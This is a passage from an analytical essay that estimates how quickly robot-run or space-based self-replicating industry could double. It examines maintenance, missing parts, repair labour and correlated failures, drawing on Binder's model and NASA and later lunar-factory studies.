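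Owners would probably replace worn-out machines before they consumed anything. If people then consumed half of what was left, the doubling times would be 1.7, 3.6 and 12 years, so growth would be slow in the heavy case but would not stop.

### Losses counted twice

Proponents could object that the calculation counts some losses twice. The tables behind b = 0.9 already include ordinary breakdowns and maintenance, so the calculation should subtract only losses beyond those. Suppose the factories in the tables were available 88 percent of the time, like the average robot cell in Sickler's data, and spent 6 percent of output on upkeep. Correcting for this shortens the doubling time from 2.1 years to 1.7 in the moderate case and from 6.7 years to 4.5 in the heavy case. The heavy case is still far slower than Binder's estimate.

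The heavy case also combines high maintenance spending with rapid wear, although owners usually maintain machines to make them last. If spending 30 percent of output on maintenance held wear to 15 percent a year, the doubling time would be 4.2 years.

Applying one availability figure to all equipment is questionable too. If robots work only 60 percent of the time, a factory can buy more of them to keep its furnaces and presses running. In Binder's model, buying the extra robots would barely slow growth. The whole stock would be available only 60 percent of the time if power stations and steel mills also stood idle 40 percent of the time, or if factories had too few spare robots to keep their other machines running.

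The model also leaves out improvement. Suppose the gross replication rate doubles with every three doublings of industry, roughly in line with the economy-wide learning estimate that Davidson and Hadshar use. In the heavy case, the doubling time then falls from 6.7 years to 4.2 after industry has doubled once and 3.1 after it has doubled twice. Near the threshold, small gains matter as much as small losses, so a poor start could improve quickly. Even a system below the threshold might eventually cross it if people kept supplying the machines it could not replace while engineers made it more reliable.

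### A single missing part

Skeptics could object that the calculation is too optimistic because it uses averages. A system that makes 99 percent of its parts still cannot grow for long without the other 1 percent. Suppose the missing parts come from plants that still need people and expand by 3 percent a year. If those plants have enough spare capacity to raise output eightfold, robot-run industry can double three times. After that, it can grow by only 3 percent a year, however reliable its robots are.

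Binder's calculation guards against part of this problem because all 398 industries have to supply one another. It could show a general shortage of semiconductors but not a shortage of one machine for making them. Binder has acknowledged that a larger sector of his model could hide a chip bottleneck, though he doubts there is one.

Designers of self-replicating space factories have studied missing parts more closely than anyone else, because replacements would have to come from Earth. Freitas and Merkle ask whether a system can make every part, whether it can make enough of each, and whether it can make them fast enough. Making a missing part takes another machine, which may itself need parts the system can't make. In a paper on the NASA team's lunar factory, Freitas and Zachary (1981) say this process ends only if making each part requires, on average, less than one new kind of part. If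 the average is 0.5, the list of parts doubles. If it is 0.9, the list becomes ten times as long, and at one it never stops growing.

Freitas and Zachary also calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of equipment. Their design used only 18 chemical elements and needed 45 kilograms of soil to be fully self-sufficient in materials. A factory that used the 84 elements in American industry would need almost 3,000. But 2 to 14 kilograms were enough for 90 percent self-sufficiency, so they suggested that importing the last 5 to 10 percent might be cheaper.

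Imports are cheap only while the system is small. If a 100-ton factory needs 4 to 10 tons of imported parts for each copy, doubling from 512 factories to 1,024 takes roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tons of imports. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016), Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues found that within a few decades, computer chips alone would become too expensive to launch. In their plan, the lunar industry therefore imports electronics at first but later builds its own chip-making machines.

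Other designs also rely on imports:

- *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) proposes a spacecraft that carries its circuitry, power cables and laser optics from Earth, because the equipment to make them would be too large and complex.
- *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) uses machines made of gears, springs and cams. They can copy themselves only until the supplies from the original probe run out.
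- Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, keeps people in charge and imports the most complicated machinery. The number of astronauts has to almost double each time the factory doubles.

Shubov's figures also show that the fastest part of a system can be a misleading guide to the whole. He estimates that a chain of about five metalworking machines, running 20 hours a day, could shape metal equal to its own mass in 12 to 20 days, or 18 to 30 times a year. That is at least 20 times the rate of 0.9 a year used here for industry as a whole, which also has to copy its mines, power stations and buildings.

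Simpler designs leave fewer possible gaps. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) favors common minerals over exotic materials for this reason, and argues that asteroid material could supply what the Moon lacks. But simple machines may be slower or less durable, which would lower b or raise d.

A robot economy on Earth could at first buy any missing parts from human-run plants. It would have difficulty later, when it needed more of some part than those plants could supply.

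### Repair in self-replicating factories

The space studies cover breakdowns in much less detail than materials. *LMF Assembly Sector*, an appendix to the NASA study, assigns four one-ton robots to a 100-ton factory for both repairs and final assembly. The estimate comes from a starship design that implied one such robot could maintain 100 tons of equipment for a century. The NASA team used four to be cautious, although nobody had built a robot that could do the job.

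Four robots working nonstop provide about 35,000 hours of labor a year, and the factory has about a million parts. If 1 percent of the parts failed each year and each repair took four hours, repairs would require 40,000 hours, leaving no time to assemble new machines. At one hour each, repairs would take 29 percent of the robots' time. The factory's ability to copy itself in a year therefore depends on a failure rate that the appendix does not estimate.

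Metzger and colleagues usually make the more cautious assumption that each generation of machines is retired once it has built the next, except for solar cells and humanoid robots. In practice, the old machines could keep working and take over from new ones that nobody could repair.

Their lunar industry starts with 12 tons of equipment landed over about 20 years and ends with 156 tons. If all 12 tons had arrived at the beginning, it would have doubled every 5.4 years. In a faster version, 41 tons grow to as much as 40,000, which is one doubling every two years if that also takes 20 years. These rates happen to be close to the heavy and moderate cases, but the lunar machines also improve with each generation and use imported electronics.

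Wear could be worse than such studies assume. *Are self replicating machines feasible* (Ellery 2016) examines whether a lunar factory could get the materials to copy itself, but leaves lunar dust for later work. Nobody has tested any of these assumptions on a working system. NASA's new leadership chose not to fund the 1980 plan, and Shubov writes that no self-replicating factory exists.

### Failures that happen together

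Average availability also doesn't show whether machines fail at different times or all at once. Suppose each of the four NASA repair robots is available 80 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all four are down at once for only about 14 hours a year. If a software fault always stops them together, they are all down for 73 days a year, although their average availability is the same. Without outside help, the outage could become permanent, since no robot would be left to repair the others.

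Large shared failures would do the most harm to a system that was already growing slowly. If one accident every ten years destroyed half of all equipment, the system would lose one doubling per decade. In the first case, this would lengthen the average doubling time by only about a month. In the moderate case, the doubling time would rise from 2.1 years to 2.6, and in the heavy case from 6.7 years to 20.

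An accident on that scale is much less likely in an economy spread over thousands of sites than in a single lunar factory. Owners could also use several robot designs, delay software updates at some sites and keep human engineers who can restart a plant. But these precautions cost money, and companies that expected to double their output every year would be tempted to standardize on whatever was fastest to build.
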